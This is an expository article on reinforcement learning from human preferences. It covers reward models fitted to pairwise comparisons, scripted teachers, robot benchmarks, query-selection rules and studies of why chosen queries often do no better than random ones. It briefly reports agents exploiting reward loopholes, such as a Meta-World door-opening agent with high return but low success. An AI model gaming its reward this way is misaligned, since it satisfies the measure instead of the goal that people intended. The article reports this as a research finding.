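# Query selection and exploration for sample-efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback

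## How does an agent learn a goal from comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, from a person's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The person neither writes a formula for the goal nor demonstrates it. A neural network learns from the judgements to score behaviour, and the agent then practises until its behaviour scores well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The wider term reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, came later and also covers other kinds of feedback, such as ratings and corrections. It became familiar to the public through ChatGPT.

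An agent can practise for days of simulated time while a person compares several hundred pairs of short clips. Human judgement is therefore scarce, and much of the research concerns which pairs to show and how to learn more from each answer.

### Rewards, policies and queries

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action (a set of forces at those joints). The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward, a numerical rating of the step. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, now usually a neural network. A sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is its return. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

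For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a suitable reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often rewards behaviour that the person doesn't want. Even when people can write a reward function, the resulting behaviour may be clumsy. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a reward function for a backflip that took two hours to write. The simulated robot trained with it did flip, but less elegantly than one that had learned from less than an hour of a person's comparisons.

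Preference-based methods drop the handwritten reward function but keep the rest of the reinforcement learning setup. In each query, a person compares two segments, which are short clips of the agent's behaviour, and says which is better. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and the person could also declare a tie or answer "can't tell". The instructions told contractors to select the clip "in which better things happen". Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent numerical scores. Very short clips saved little effort because raters still needed time to understand the situation.

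### The loop of acting, asking and learning

Most later work modifies the 2017 system, which maintains a policy and a reward model. The reward model is a network that predicts how much reward a step should receive.

Suppose the goal is for a robot to do a backflip. At first its policy is random and it mostly falls over. The system sends a person pairs of clips of this behaviour, and the person might prefer the clip in which the robot leaves the ground. Supervised learning fits the reward model to that answer and the earlier ones. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the policy to increase the predicted reward, just as it would with a reward from the environment. The robot now jumps more often, so the next clips show various kinds of jumps, and the person can start to favour those with some rotation.

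These processes run in parallel, so the agent keeps training while the person decides on an answer. The agent also keeps asking for comparisons throughout training, because an improving policy reaches states that the reward model has never scored, and collecting every answer at the start could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the questions then became less frequent as training continued.

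Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a random resample of the answers, and averaged their normalised predictions. Disagreement between the models takes little extra computation to measure and shows where the reward is still uncertain given the answers so far. The system used this disagreement to choose its queries.

### From answers to scores

How does "the left one is better" become a number? The reward model gives every step a score. Write R(A) for the sum of the scores over all the steps of segment A. The system then assumes that

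P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It is closely related to the Elo rating system in chess, which uses the gap in points between two players to predict the chance of a win. If segment A scores 3 and segment B scores 2, then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 20.1/27.5, or 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

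Training looks for scores that make the recorded answers likely. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[y(A) · log P(A preferred to B) + y(B) · log P(B preferred to A)].

Here y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0 if the person chose A, the values are reversed if the person chose B, and both are one half for a tie. The system discards "can't tell" answers. In the example, an answer of A gives a loss of −log 0.73, about 0.31, while an answer of B gives about 1.31. The less expected answer, B, also has a stronger effect on the network, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is 0.73 in size for B and 0.27 for A. The sum of these effects over all the stored comparisons determines the scores. Because people judge whole clips but the network scores single steps, the model needs many comparisons to identify which moments in a clip led to the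 preference.

The formula implies that a wide enough gap makes the answer practically certain, but people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. Summing without discounting also assumes the person doesn't care when in the clip something good happens. A more basic limit is that giving each segment one score forces preferences into a single order. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that real preferences can run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

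### What the 2017 system achieved

Earlier work of this kind dealt with small problems, often using hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues combined the approach with deep neural networks and tested it on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. To keep the environment from revealing the goal, they blanked out the score on the game screens and removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, since an agent could learn from that rule alone that falling is bad.

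On the robot tasks, agents learned from either 700 human labels or 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones, which a program produced by choosing the clip that had earned more of the task's real reward. With 700 labels the agents nearly matched agents trained directly on the real reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels they did slightly better than the directly trained agents, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged walker. There human labels were clearly better, apparently because people were asked to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

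The Atari games were harder, and each received 5,500 human queries. Human labels worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, a game of hopping between coloured blocks, the agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the standard algorithm because random exploration seldom leads to overtaking another car, while the human raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

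These human results rest on less evidence than the synthetic ones. Each human curve shows a single run, while the synthetic curves average five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. On two of the eight robot tasks, one of the researchers supplied the human feedback. The experiments show convincingly that the method works with real people, but the exact ratio of human to synthetic efficiency is less reliable.

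Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query, so each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The paper's best-known figure is that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. In Atari, 5,500 queries, each with two clips of 25 steps, cover 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps in a run. But the percentage depends on the length of training as much as on the number of queries, so it is smaller when the agent learns slowly. To teach a new behaviour in Enduro, keeping level with other cars, the researchers used about 1,300 queries and only 4 million frames, and the same calculation gives at least 1.6%.

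Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for an Atari run cost about $25, while about 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because labour and computing cost about the same, they concluded that further savings in feedback were already running into diminishing returns. That was reasonable for clips that anyone can judge in a few seconds, but it did not carry over to language models. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with a typical delivery period of six weeks, and warns that much of what a laboratory buys may never reach the final model. A dataset for a language model and the labels for one Atari game are very different purchases, but at these prices, reducing the number of labels clearly matters again.

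### Feedback efficiency and sample efficiency

Feedback efficiency is how few human answers an agent needs to reach a given performance, and sample efficiency is how few steps it needs in the environment. Learning the backflip took around 900 answers and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI described this as "promising sample efficiency", referring to the small number of answers. Work on language models often uses the term in the same way.

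Sample efficiency depends heavily on whether an algorithm reuses old experience. On-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done, then discard the data. Off-policy algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, including steps taken by earlier versions of the policy. Off-policy learning therefore needs fewer steps, though Kaufmann and colleagues note that on-policy training is usually more stable. Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy methods for stability, because their reward model kept changing and a replay buffer would have filled up with scores from outdated versions of it.

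An algorithm can reduce the number of environment steps an agent needs without reducing the number of answers it needs, and vice versa. With a finished reward model, replacing an on-policy learner with an off-policy one will probably reduce the steps, but it doesn't change how many answers went into the reward model. *SURF* (2022) instead gets more out of a fixed set of answers by using data augmentation and semi-supervised learning, which lets it also learn from clips that no one has judged. On a simulated window-opening task with 400 queries, SURF reached the performance of an agent trained on the real reward, while PEBBLE, the earlier method it builds on, stayed far behind with the same number of queries. This would be a gain in feedback efficiency even if SURF needed just as many environment steps.

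Feedback efficiency and sample efficiency are not fully independent, however. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, argue that the 2017 system's sample-inefficient algorithms also made it need more feedback, because a person had to supervise a long learning process. Their method switches to off-policy learning and aims to reduce both feedback and practice. For a simulated robot, human answers are usually harder to obtain than practice. With a physical robot, practice wears out hardware, so the hours of practice may matter just as much.

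### Scripted teachers

Most published figures on feedback efficiency come from experiments that replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query using the task's real reward function. The agent never sees that function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, describes the simplest version, which adds up the real reward over each segment and prefers the segment with the larger sum. If the sums are 12.1 and 12.0, this teacher always picks the first segment.

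A scripted teacher answers instantly and is free to use, so researchers can easily repeat an experiment ten times. It also lets them use the real reward to measure exactly how well the agent has met the goal, which no one can do when the goal is only in a person's mind. B-Pref divides the average return of the preference-trained agent by that of an agent trained directly on the real reward, so a value of 1 means that learning from comparisons did not lower the average return. To measure feedback efficiency, Lee and colleagues vary the maximum number of queries and see how the ratio changes.

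A scripted teacher needs a reward formula, but the method is meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write down. A perfectly consistent teacher is also an unrealistic stand-in for a person, so B-Pref includes teachers that make mistakes, skip queries or declare ties. A result with the perfect teacher is best read as the number of answers a method would need if people never made mistakes and wanted exactly what the formula rewards.

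### The two usual test suites

The tasks come mostly from two collections of simulated robots. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) offers physical control problems from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body. Research on preferences favours the walking and running tasks. In Cheetah, the reward for a two-legged planar runner is proportional to its forward speed, up to 10 metres per second. In Walker, the reward combines an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. Nearly every task in the suite gives a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so scores run from 0 to 1,000 and are easy to compare across tasks. The suite is old but still in use. *V-Simba* (2026), on learning control from images, treats it as a standard benchmark but leaves out the easy tasks because they are no longer difficult enough.

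Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or sweeping an object into a hole. Its usual measure is the success rate. Success often means that the object ends up within a set distance of its target, such as the 5 centimetres described in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024).

A scripted teacher on Meta-World still needs a step-by-step reward, but the suite has had two versions of its reward functions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the second version had at some point overwritten the first, with little documentation, and that published results mixed the two. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward climbs to around 1,200 at success, while the new one stops at 10. One method for training on ten tasks at once succeeded 26% of the time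 with the old rewards and 74% with the new. McLean and colleagues did not study preferences, but a teacher scripted from the old rewards may well rank two clips differently from one scripted from the new, so comparing query counts across papers is risky unless each paper states which version it used.

A high reward does not always mean that the agent has finished the task. In the experiments in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the agent with the highest return on Meta-World's door-opening task had a relatively low success rate, which suggests it had found a loophole in the reward function. A teacher that judges by such a reward will consistently prefer behavior that exploits the loophole.

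The number of answers needed also differs between suites. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used 50 to 500 scripted queries on walking and running tasks and 2,500 to 10,000 on two Meta-World tasks. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that earlier methods needed up to 50,000 on some Meta-World tasks. One reason it gives is that certain tasks come in stages, so no one can judge where the arm should carry a block until it has learned to grasp one. A program can easily supply 50,000 answers, but a person taking four seconds over each would need about 55 hours.

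## How does it choose which comparison to ask for?

A pool of 1,000 clips contains 499,500 possible pairs, and a person will judge perhaps a few hundred of them. Many of the other comparisons would add little information. If the reward model already scores walking far above lying on the floor, comparing them again will hardly change it. A system can avoid such pairs by using a scoring rule, called an acquisition function, to estimate how useful the answer to each comparison would be, and then sending the highest-scoring pairs to the person. Researchers have proposed many acquisition functions, largely because the ideal one takes too much computation.

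### What an answer is worth

The ideal score is the expected value of information, which is how much better the agent will behave, on average, once it has the answer. Suppose a robot can walk, which the person values at 6, or hop, which is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. Without asking, the robot should walk, because hopping is worth only 5 on average. If it first asks about hopping, half the time it will hop and get 10, and half the time it will walk and get 6. The average rises from 6 to 8, so the question is worth 2. Suppose the robot can also crawl, which is worth 5 or 0 with equal probability. A question about crawling would settle just as much uncertainty, but it is worth nothing because the robot would walk whatever the answer.

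In symbols, let J(π) be the value of policy π to the person and let y stand for the possible answers to query Q. Then

value of Q = Σ P(y | Q) · max E[J(π) | y] − max E[J(π)],

where the sum runs over the answers and each maximum runs over all policies.

Each maximum takes only a comparison of two or three numbers for the walking robot, but a full run of reinforcement learning for a deep agent. To score one candidate pair, the system would have to refit the reward model for each possible answer, train a policy on each result, and compare the policies across everything the person might want. Choosing the 5,500 queries for one of the 2017 Atari games from 55,000 candidates would take 110,000 training runs. At a day and $25 each, that comes to about 300 years of computing and $2.75 million. Even then, the calculation would account only for the next question, although some questions are useful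 mainly because of the follow-up they make possible. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they would ideally choose queries by their expected value of information, but left this to future work.

### Early methods for simple rewards

The calculation is easier when the reward has a simple form. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had an agent demonstrate one new behaviour at a time, after which an expert said whether it beat the best one so far. They summarised each trajectory as a list of numbers u, the fraction of time the agent spent in each of several groups of similar sensor and motor readings. The expert's valuation was then a weighted sum w·u with unknown weights w. Their method builds on a criterion from recommender systems, the expected utility of selection:

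score(u) = E[max(w·u, w·u_best)].

The average is over all the weights consistent with the expert's answers so far. Under some of these weights, a new behaviour is better than the current best. The behaviour scores well if those weights are reasonably likely and give it a high value. The agent can therefore choose to demonstrate a behaviour that is unlikely to beat the current best, because it can always keep the current best if the expert dislikes the new one.

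This average was still intractable over a continuous space of weights. Akrour and colleagues replaced each group with a single representative set of weights, found with a support vector machine (a standard way to fit a linear ranking), and used the quality of the fit to estimate how likely the group was. In an artificial test with 1,000 candidates, this shortcut came close to an estimate from 10,000 sampled weight vectors. As the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, it became less accurate and lost its advantage over random choice.

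They also tried the full method on two small control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a simulated cancer patient. After about 15 answers from a simulated expert, the agent matched a method that started with an expert's demonstration. The policies were networks with only 37 and 397 weights, so the result gives little reason to expect the same approximation to work for a modern network.

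Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published a Bayesian method in the same year. According to Christiano and colleagues, it treats the reward as the distance to an unknown target policy, and its experiments used synthetic answers drawn from the method's own model of the person. In 2014, Daniel and colleagues chose queries by the uncertainty in the reward estimate, and the 2017 system took a similar approach. Measuring uncertainty takes far less computation than measuring value, because scoring a pair no longer requires training a policy. The drawback is that the crawling question now scores as well as the hopping question.

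### One example, six rules

Suppose a system keeps three reward models, and each predicts the probability that the person will prefer the first clip of a pair. For pair A, all three predict 0.5. For pair B, they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average prediction, p̄, is 0.5 for both pairs.

Several of the rules use entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. For a choice with probability p,

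H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. The rules score the two pairs as follows.

| Rule | Score for a pair | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | the same for every pair | tied | tied |
| Entropy of the average | H(p̄) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the entropies | mean of H(p₁), H(p₂), H(p₃) | 1 bit | 0.65 bits |
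| Ensemble disagreement | variance of p₁, p₂, p₃ | 0 | 0.107 |
| Volume removal | the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Information gain | H(p̄) − mean of H(p₁), H(p₂), H(p₃) | 0 bits | 0.35 bits |

Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. It needs no computation and doesn't rely on uncertainty estimates, which can be wrong, but many of its questions are about pairs whose answers all the models already predict correctly.

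Selecting by entropy picks the comparisons whose answers are hardest to predict. The usual version computes the entropy of the models' average prediction, which is 1 bit for both pairs because both averages are 0.5. Averaging each model's entropy instead is worse, because it ranks pair A above pair B.

Pair A is useless for telling the three models apart. Suppose each model is equally likely to be right. All three predicted a 50% chance that the person would prefer the first clip of pair A, so each stays at 33% whichever clip the person prefers. The clips may be equally good, in which case the person is choosing at random, and asking again would only record another random choice. If the person prefers the first clip of pair B, however, the model that predicted 0.1 drops from 33% to 7%, the one that predicted 0.5 stays at 33%, and the one that predicted 0.9 rises to 60%.

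Information gain measures this difference. The uncertainty over which model is right is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, before the answer about pair B and 1.23 bits afterwards. The drop of 0.35 bits matches the figure in the table. The two calculations always agree, but the one in the table is easier because it needs only the models' predictions. Statisticians have used information gain to design experiments since the 1950s. Subtracting the average entropy also favours questions that a person can answer with confidence.

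The zero for pair A depends on one of the three models being right. If the person would always choose the first clip, all three are wrong, and an answer would help correct them. Neither disagreement nor information gain can detect an error that all the models share. A real ensemble would also shift slightly after any answer, because training moves every prediction towards that answer.

Ensemble disagreement also puts pair B first and takes almost no computation, but the variance of the predictions doesn't depend on their average. Predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same variance as predictions of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25, yet the information gain is 0.019 bits for the first set and 0.041 bits for the second. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) defines disagreement as the variance of the predicted winners, which loses even more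 detail. With three models, every two-to-one split then gets the same score, whether the predictions are 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 or 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9.

Volume removal treats every possible reward function as a point in space. Each answer removes part of the space, and the rule picks the question whose less informative answer removes the most. Sadigh and colleagues used this approach for robot preferences in 2017. Because people make mistakes, an answer usually makes a reward function less plausible rather than ruling it out, to the extent that the function predicted a different answer. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, the expected amount removed is 1 − p̄ if the person chooses the first clip and p̄ if they choose the second, so the score depends only on the average prediction. Pairs A and B tie again, and a clip paired with itself would get the highest possible score.

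If people never made mistakes or found two clips equally good, every model could predict exactly 0 or 1, and disagreement, volume removal, information gain and the entropy of the average would all rank pairs in the same order. With noisy answers, information gain has the strongest justification of the rules in the table. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports that information gain outperformed volume removal in earlier studies, both at recovering the reward weights and at predicting answers to new queries.

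### Ten candidates for every question

Calculating information gain requires a set of plausible reward models. Researchers can sample thousands of them when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, but training thousands of neural networks is impractical. Christiano and colleagues instead trained three networks and used the disagreement rule.

The system first draws ten times as many pairs of clips as the person will see. All three networks predict the preferred clip in each pair, and the system keeps the tenth of the pairs on which their predictions vary most. For 700 queries on a robot task, it would examine about 7,000 pairs. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation. On some tasks it did worse than random choice, which later work has examined.

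The 2017 experiments could use a crude rule for choosing comparisons partly because people can compare short clips quickly. Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. The 2017 experiments used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, but less than ten times as much human time.

Choosing many queries at once causes a further problem, because the highest-scoring pairs tend to resemble one another. Suppose ten near-copies of pair B top the list. Each scores 0.35 bits, so their scores add up to 3.5 bits, but the uncertainty about which of the three models is right is only 1.58 bits. After the first answer, a second copy adds only 0.22 bits if the person judges it afresh, and nothing if they repeat their first answer.

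A system that asks one question at a time can rescore the pool after every answer, but the person has to wait for each update. In 2018, Biyik and Sadigh studied how to choose queries in batches. A common solution is to shortlist the high-scoring pairs and then keep a varied subset of them. This requires a measure of how similar two queries are, and it skips some pairs with higher individual scores than some it keeps.

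### Which errors in the reward matter

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the reward equally. Ellis and colleagues argue that this wastes questions, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. If one weight in the reward affects only a few rare trajectories, an information-gain rule will still select questions about it, even though learning its exact value will seldom change which of two trajectories the agent should prefer.

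Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed one alternative in 2020, based on regret. Their rule looks for two plausible reward functions whose best trajectories would each score very poorly under the other function, and shows the person those two trajectories. This is much closer to the value of information because it focuses on mistakes that would lose a lot of reward, but it requires an efficient way to find the best trajectory for any reward function. For a deep agent, that again means a training run for every candidate reward function.

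Ellis and colleagues instead let the designer specify what the learned reward is for. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree in the ways that matter, such as whether they rank a set of trajectories alike. The score of a query is

score(Q) = Σ E[P(y | Q, w) · P(y | Q, w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(y | Q, w″)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers and w, w′ and w″ are random draws from the current belief about the reward. The score is the agreement to expect between two random draws once the person has answered. When every plausible reward function agrees with every other in the chosen sense, further questions are pointless, even if the exact weights are still unknown. A system can draw one set of samples and reuse it to score every candidate, without training a policy.

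Suppose the three models from the earlier example rank all the relevant trajectories in the same order, and let f be 0 for two models that agree on the ranking and −1 for two that don't. Pair B scores 0, no better than pair A, although its information gain is still 0.35 bits. Now suppose the model that predicted 0.9 ranks the trajectories differently from the other two. Before the question, two models drawn at random disagree 44% of the time. After an answer about pair B, the expected rate is 30%, so the question is worth asking.

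In Ellis and colleagues' experiments, people answered questions in one setting and the learned reward had to work in another. The synthetic test used a reward with 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the new setting. In a simulated feeding task, the system learned where a patient wanted the spoon by asking about one model of robot arm, and the researchers then tested the reward on another. In the third test, the system learned a measure of writing quality from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and applied it to a philosophy forum. The researchers' rules beat information gain in all three tests, by up to 85%.

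Part of that advantage comes from the new rules being able to use examples from the setting where the reward will be applied, while information gain ignores that setting. The tests are therefore good evidence for telling the system where the reward will be used, but weaker evidence for the new rules when the reward is learned and used in the same setting. The advice to match f to the goal also failed once. On the Reddit task, a rule based on predicting answers matched rankings better than the rule designed for rankings. Every answer was simulated, and the tests measured the learned rewards rather than the behaviour of agents trained on them. Ellis and colleagues left deep networks, for which their sampling is much harder, to future work.

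### Estimating uncertainty in larger networks

Information gain and the rules of Ellis and colleagues both need many plausible reward models. Zhou and Biyik try to provide them without training an ensemble. Their method, PreferenceEKF, adapts the extended Kalman filter, a standard robotics tool for tracking a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the reward network's weights, and each human answer is a measurement.

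The filter keeps a best guess for the weights and a covariance matrix, a table that records how uncertain the guess is and how errors in different weights are related. A small network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights, so the full table would have about 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which cuts the table to 40,000 entries. To find those directions, they train the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, save 200 snapshots during training, and extract the main directions in which the snapshots differ. Random directions also work and don't need labels in advance.

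After each answer, the filter updates its guess:

new guess = old guess + K · (actual answer − predicted probability).

The factor K is larger when the weights relevant to that pair are uncertain and when the prediction was close to 50%. The update also shrinks the covariance. It uses only the latest answer, whereas an ensemble must usually retrain on all earlier answers to avoid forgetting them. The system then draws 100 sets of weights from the updated belief, builds a complete reward network from each, and uses the networks' predictions to estimate the information gain of the candidate pairs.

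Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots and mazes. For each task, the system could choose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and a program answered them, getting 5 to 15% wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers significantly better than an ensemble of five networks and ran about five times faster. A method that samples the final layer of the network predicted about as well, but took 13 hours, compared with 12 minutes for PreferenceEKF. The speed comparison favours PreferenceEKF because the other methods retrained on all the data after every answer. But when Zhou and Biyik gave them the same amount of computation as PreferenceEKF, the methods that rely on ordinary gradient training failed to fit the answers.

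The advantage seems to come from how PreferenceEKF learns rather than how it selects questions, because a version that selected them at random did about equally well. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods gave similar results, so the better predictions did not produce better behaviour. A reward model can predict more answers correctly without changing what the agent does, which is another example of the gap between information and value.

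The filter also has to represent its uncertainty as a single bell-shaped distribution around one best guess, so it suits one person's preferences better than the mixed preferences of a group. Its results are sensitive to the noise levels the user sets, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

### Producing clips worth comparing

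An acquisition function can only choose from the clips in the pool. Many robot policies are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state, so they produce only one path from a given start to a given goal. To get two different clips, the system has to change the scene, and the person then has to compare, say, a robot rounding a chair with a robot crossing an empty room. Language models don't have this problem because they can produce several responses to the same prompt.

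de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz (2024), in *EnQuery*, give a navigating robot a similar ability by training four policies to behave differently in the same scene. All four start as copies of one trained policy. Further training then adds a term to the loss of each policy i,

extra loss = −κ · α(d) · Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

where aᵢ is the action of policy i, the sum runs over the other three policies, and κ sets the strength of the term. The loss falls as the actions grow further apart. The factor α(d) shrinks with the distance d to the goal, so the paths can spread out early and come together at the end. A separate penalty discourages policies from driving in loops just to be different. The four policies reached the goal in 91% of trials, compared with 94% for the original policy, and success fell quickly when the researchers made the diversity term stronger.

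For each query, EnQuery picks two of the four paths at random. A simulated person prefers the path that stays further from a human standing in the room. De Heuvel and colleagues compared these queries with ones that used random four-second clips from different scenes. With fewer than 18 queries, the reward model trained on EnQuery's varied paths predicted preferences more accurately, but from 18 queries onwards the random clips did better. The robot's behaviour followed the same pattern. After 15 queries, its closest approach to the human averaged 3.2 metres with EnQuery and 2.5 metres with random clips, up from 1.2 metres before any preference training. After 60 queries, it averaged 2.1 metres with EnQuery and 2.7 metres with random clips.

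Extra answers made the EnQuery robot worse at keeping its distance, perhaps because four policies offer only a limited range of paths and later questions added little new information. EnQuery also showed complete paths within one scene, while the baseline showed short clips from different scenes, so some of EnQuery's early advantage may come from the longer clips rather than from the variety of the policies.

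## Why do carefully chosen queries sometimes do no better than random ones?

Selection rules should reduce the number of answers an agent needs, but in experiments they often save few or none. One reason is that most rules select queries by how much the answers would improve the reward model as a whole, while the agent depends on the part that covers its own behaviour. This explains many of the disappointing results, but not the earliest ones.

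### Early comparisons with random choice

Christiano and colleagues tested a version of their 2017 system that differed only in picking queries at random instead of by ensemble disagreement. They used 700 synthetic labels on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. Choosing by disagreement had no consistent advantage, and on some tasks it made the agent worse.

Four years later, Lee and colleagues compared uniform, disagreement and entropy sampling in PEBBLE, using 1,400 queries and ten runs for each rule on the walking and running tasks. Both uncertainty rules beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, a four-legged walker, but not on Walker or Cheetah. Similarly, on Meta-World, the choice of rule made little difference when a robot arm had to close a drawer or open a window, but the uncertainty rules generally did better on the harder tasks. Lee and colleagues note that Ibarz and colleagues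 observed something similar in 2018.

The size of the budget may explain part of this pattern. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the real reward on all three walking and running tasks. If uniform sampling also matches that agent on Walker and Cheetah, a better selection rule can't raise the final score. A rule meant to reduce the number of answers needed has to be tested with a budget small enough that answers are scarce. Some later experiments on Walker used only 60 to 150 queries.

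### Asking every question at the start

In another of the 2017 tests, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead of throughout, which hurt performance much more clearly. On Atari, this version performed poorly even though it had 5,000 labels, almost as many as the full system. Its reward model captured only part of the real reward, for instance in Pong.

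In that game, a player wins a point by hitting the ball past the opponent's paddle and loses one by missing it. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

This is probably because an untrained player misses most balls. Early clips contain many lost points and few won ones, so comparing them gives plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good. Once the agent could return every ball, it played volleys unlike anything the teacher had judged. If the teacher had been asked questions throughout training, some of the later clips would have come from these volleys, and the teacher could have preferred a clip in which the agent scored.

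So how useful an answer is depends on what the policy is doing when the answer arrives. The full 2017 system already allowed for this in a small way on Atari by training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new answers would carry enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed.

### Questions about places the agent no longer visits

Off-policy methods such as PEBBLE can have a milder form of the same problem even when they ask questions throughout training. They draw candidate clips from stored experience, and many of these clips show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this is why elaborate selection rules often gain so little. Suppose a robot is learning to grasp blocks, and the system asks about clips in which its arm swings around far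 from the table. The answer may correct a large error in the reward model without helping the robot improve its grip.

They demonstrated the problem with a simple navigation task in which an agent has to get from (1, 1) to (10, 10) in an open square. A step can change both coordinates by up to 1, so the fastest route takes nine steps. The real reward at each step is the negative of the distance to the goal, and a scripted teacher uses it to compare five-step segments.

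Hu and colleagues trained PEBBLE on this task with uniform sampling, with disagreement sampling, and with queries taken from the agent's most recent movements. Each agent got eight queries, one at a time, with the first chosen by uniform sampling. They then plotted the next few queries on a map of the places the current policy visited. Uniform and disagreement sampling typically chose segments outside this area. The recent segments lay inside it, and the agent that used them performed considerably better.

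The reward learned from recent segments also penalised detours more heavily than the real reward, a distance formula, and this may have made it easier to learn from. A reward model can evidently help an agent without accurately copying the real reward.

### The error-bound argument

Hu and colleagues support the idea with a short calculation. Many off-policy agents, including PEBBLE, train a second network called a Q-function, which predicts the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. This total is discounted, so each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number slightly below 1. The policy then shifts towards actions with high predicted totals.

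Let ε be the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits. Let α be the average error, over the same states and actions, that the Q-function adds because its own training is imperfect. Then

average error in predicted value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α.

Along a trajectory, a reward error of ε contributes ε at the current step, γε at the next, γ²ε at the one after that, and so on. These terms add up to ε / (1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99, the setting in Hu and colleagues' experiments. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 100, so an average reward error of 0.02 shifts the predicted value by at most 2 points out of 100, plus α.

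The bound doesn't include the reward model's errors in states the policy never visits. A query that halves the error in such a state leaves ε unchanged, while one that yields a smaller reduction in error on the agent's current behaviour lowers it.

Hu and colleagues offer the bound as an intuition, and it has two weaknesses. The sum assumes that the mix of visited states stays the same from one step to the next, which is reasonable for a robot that has settled into a steady walk but not for an agent on its way from a start to a goal. More importantly, the bound concerns how accurately the agent values its current behavior. A robot that has only crawled could have a perfect reward model for crawling, with ε and α both zero, and still have no information about whether walking would be better.

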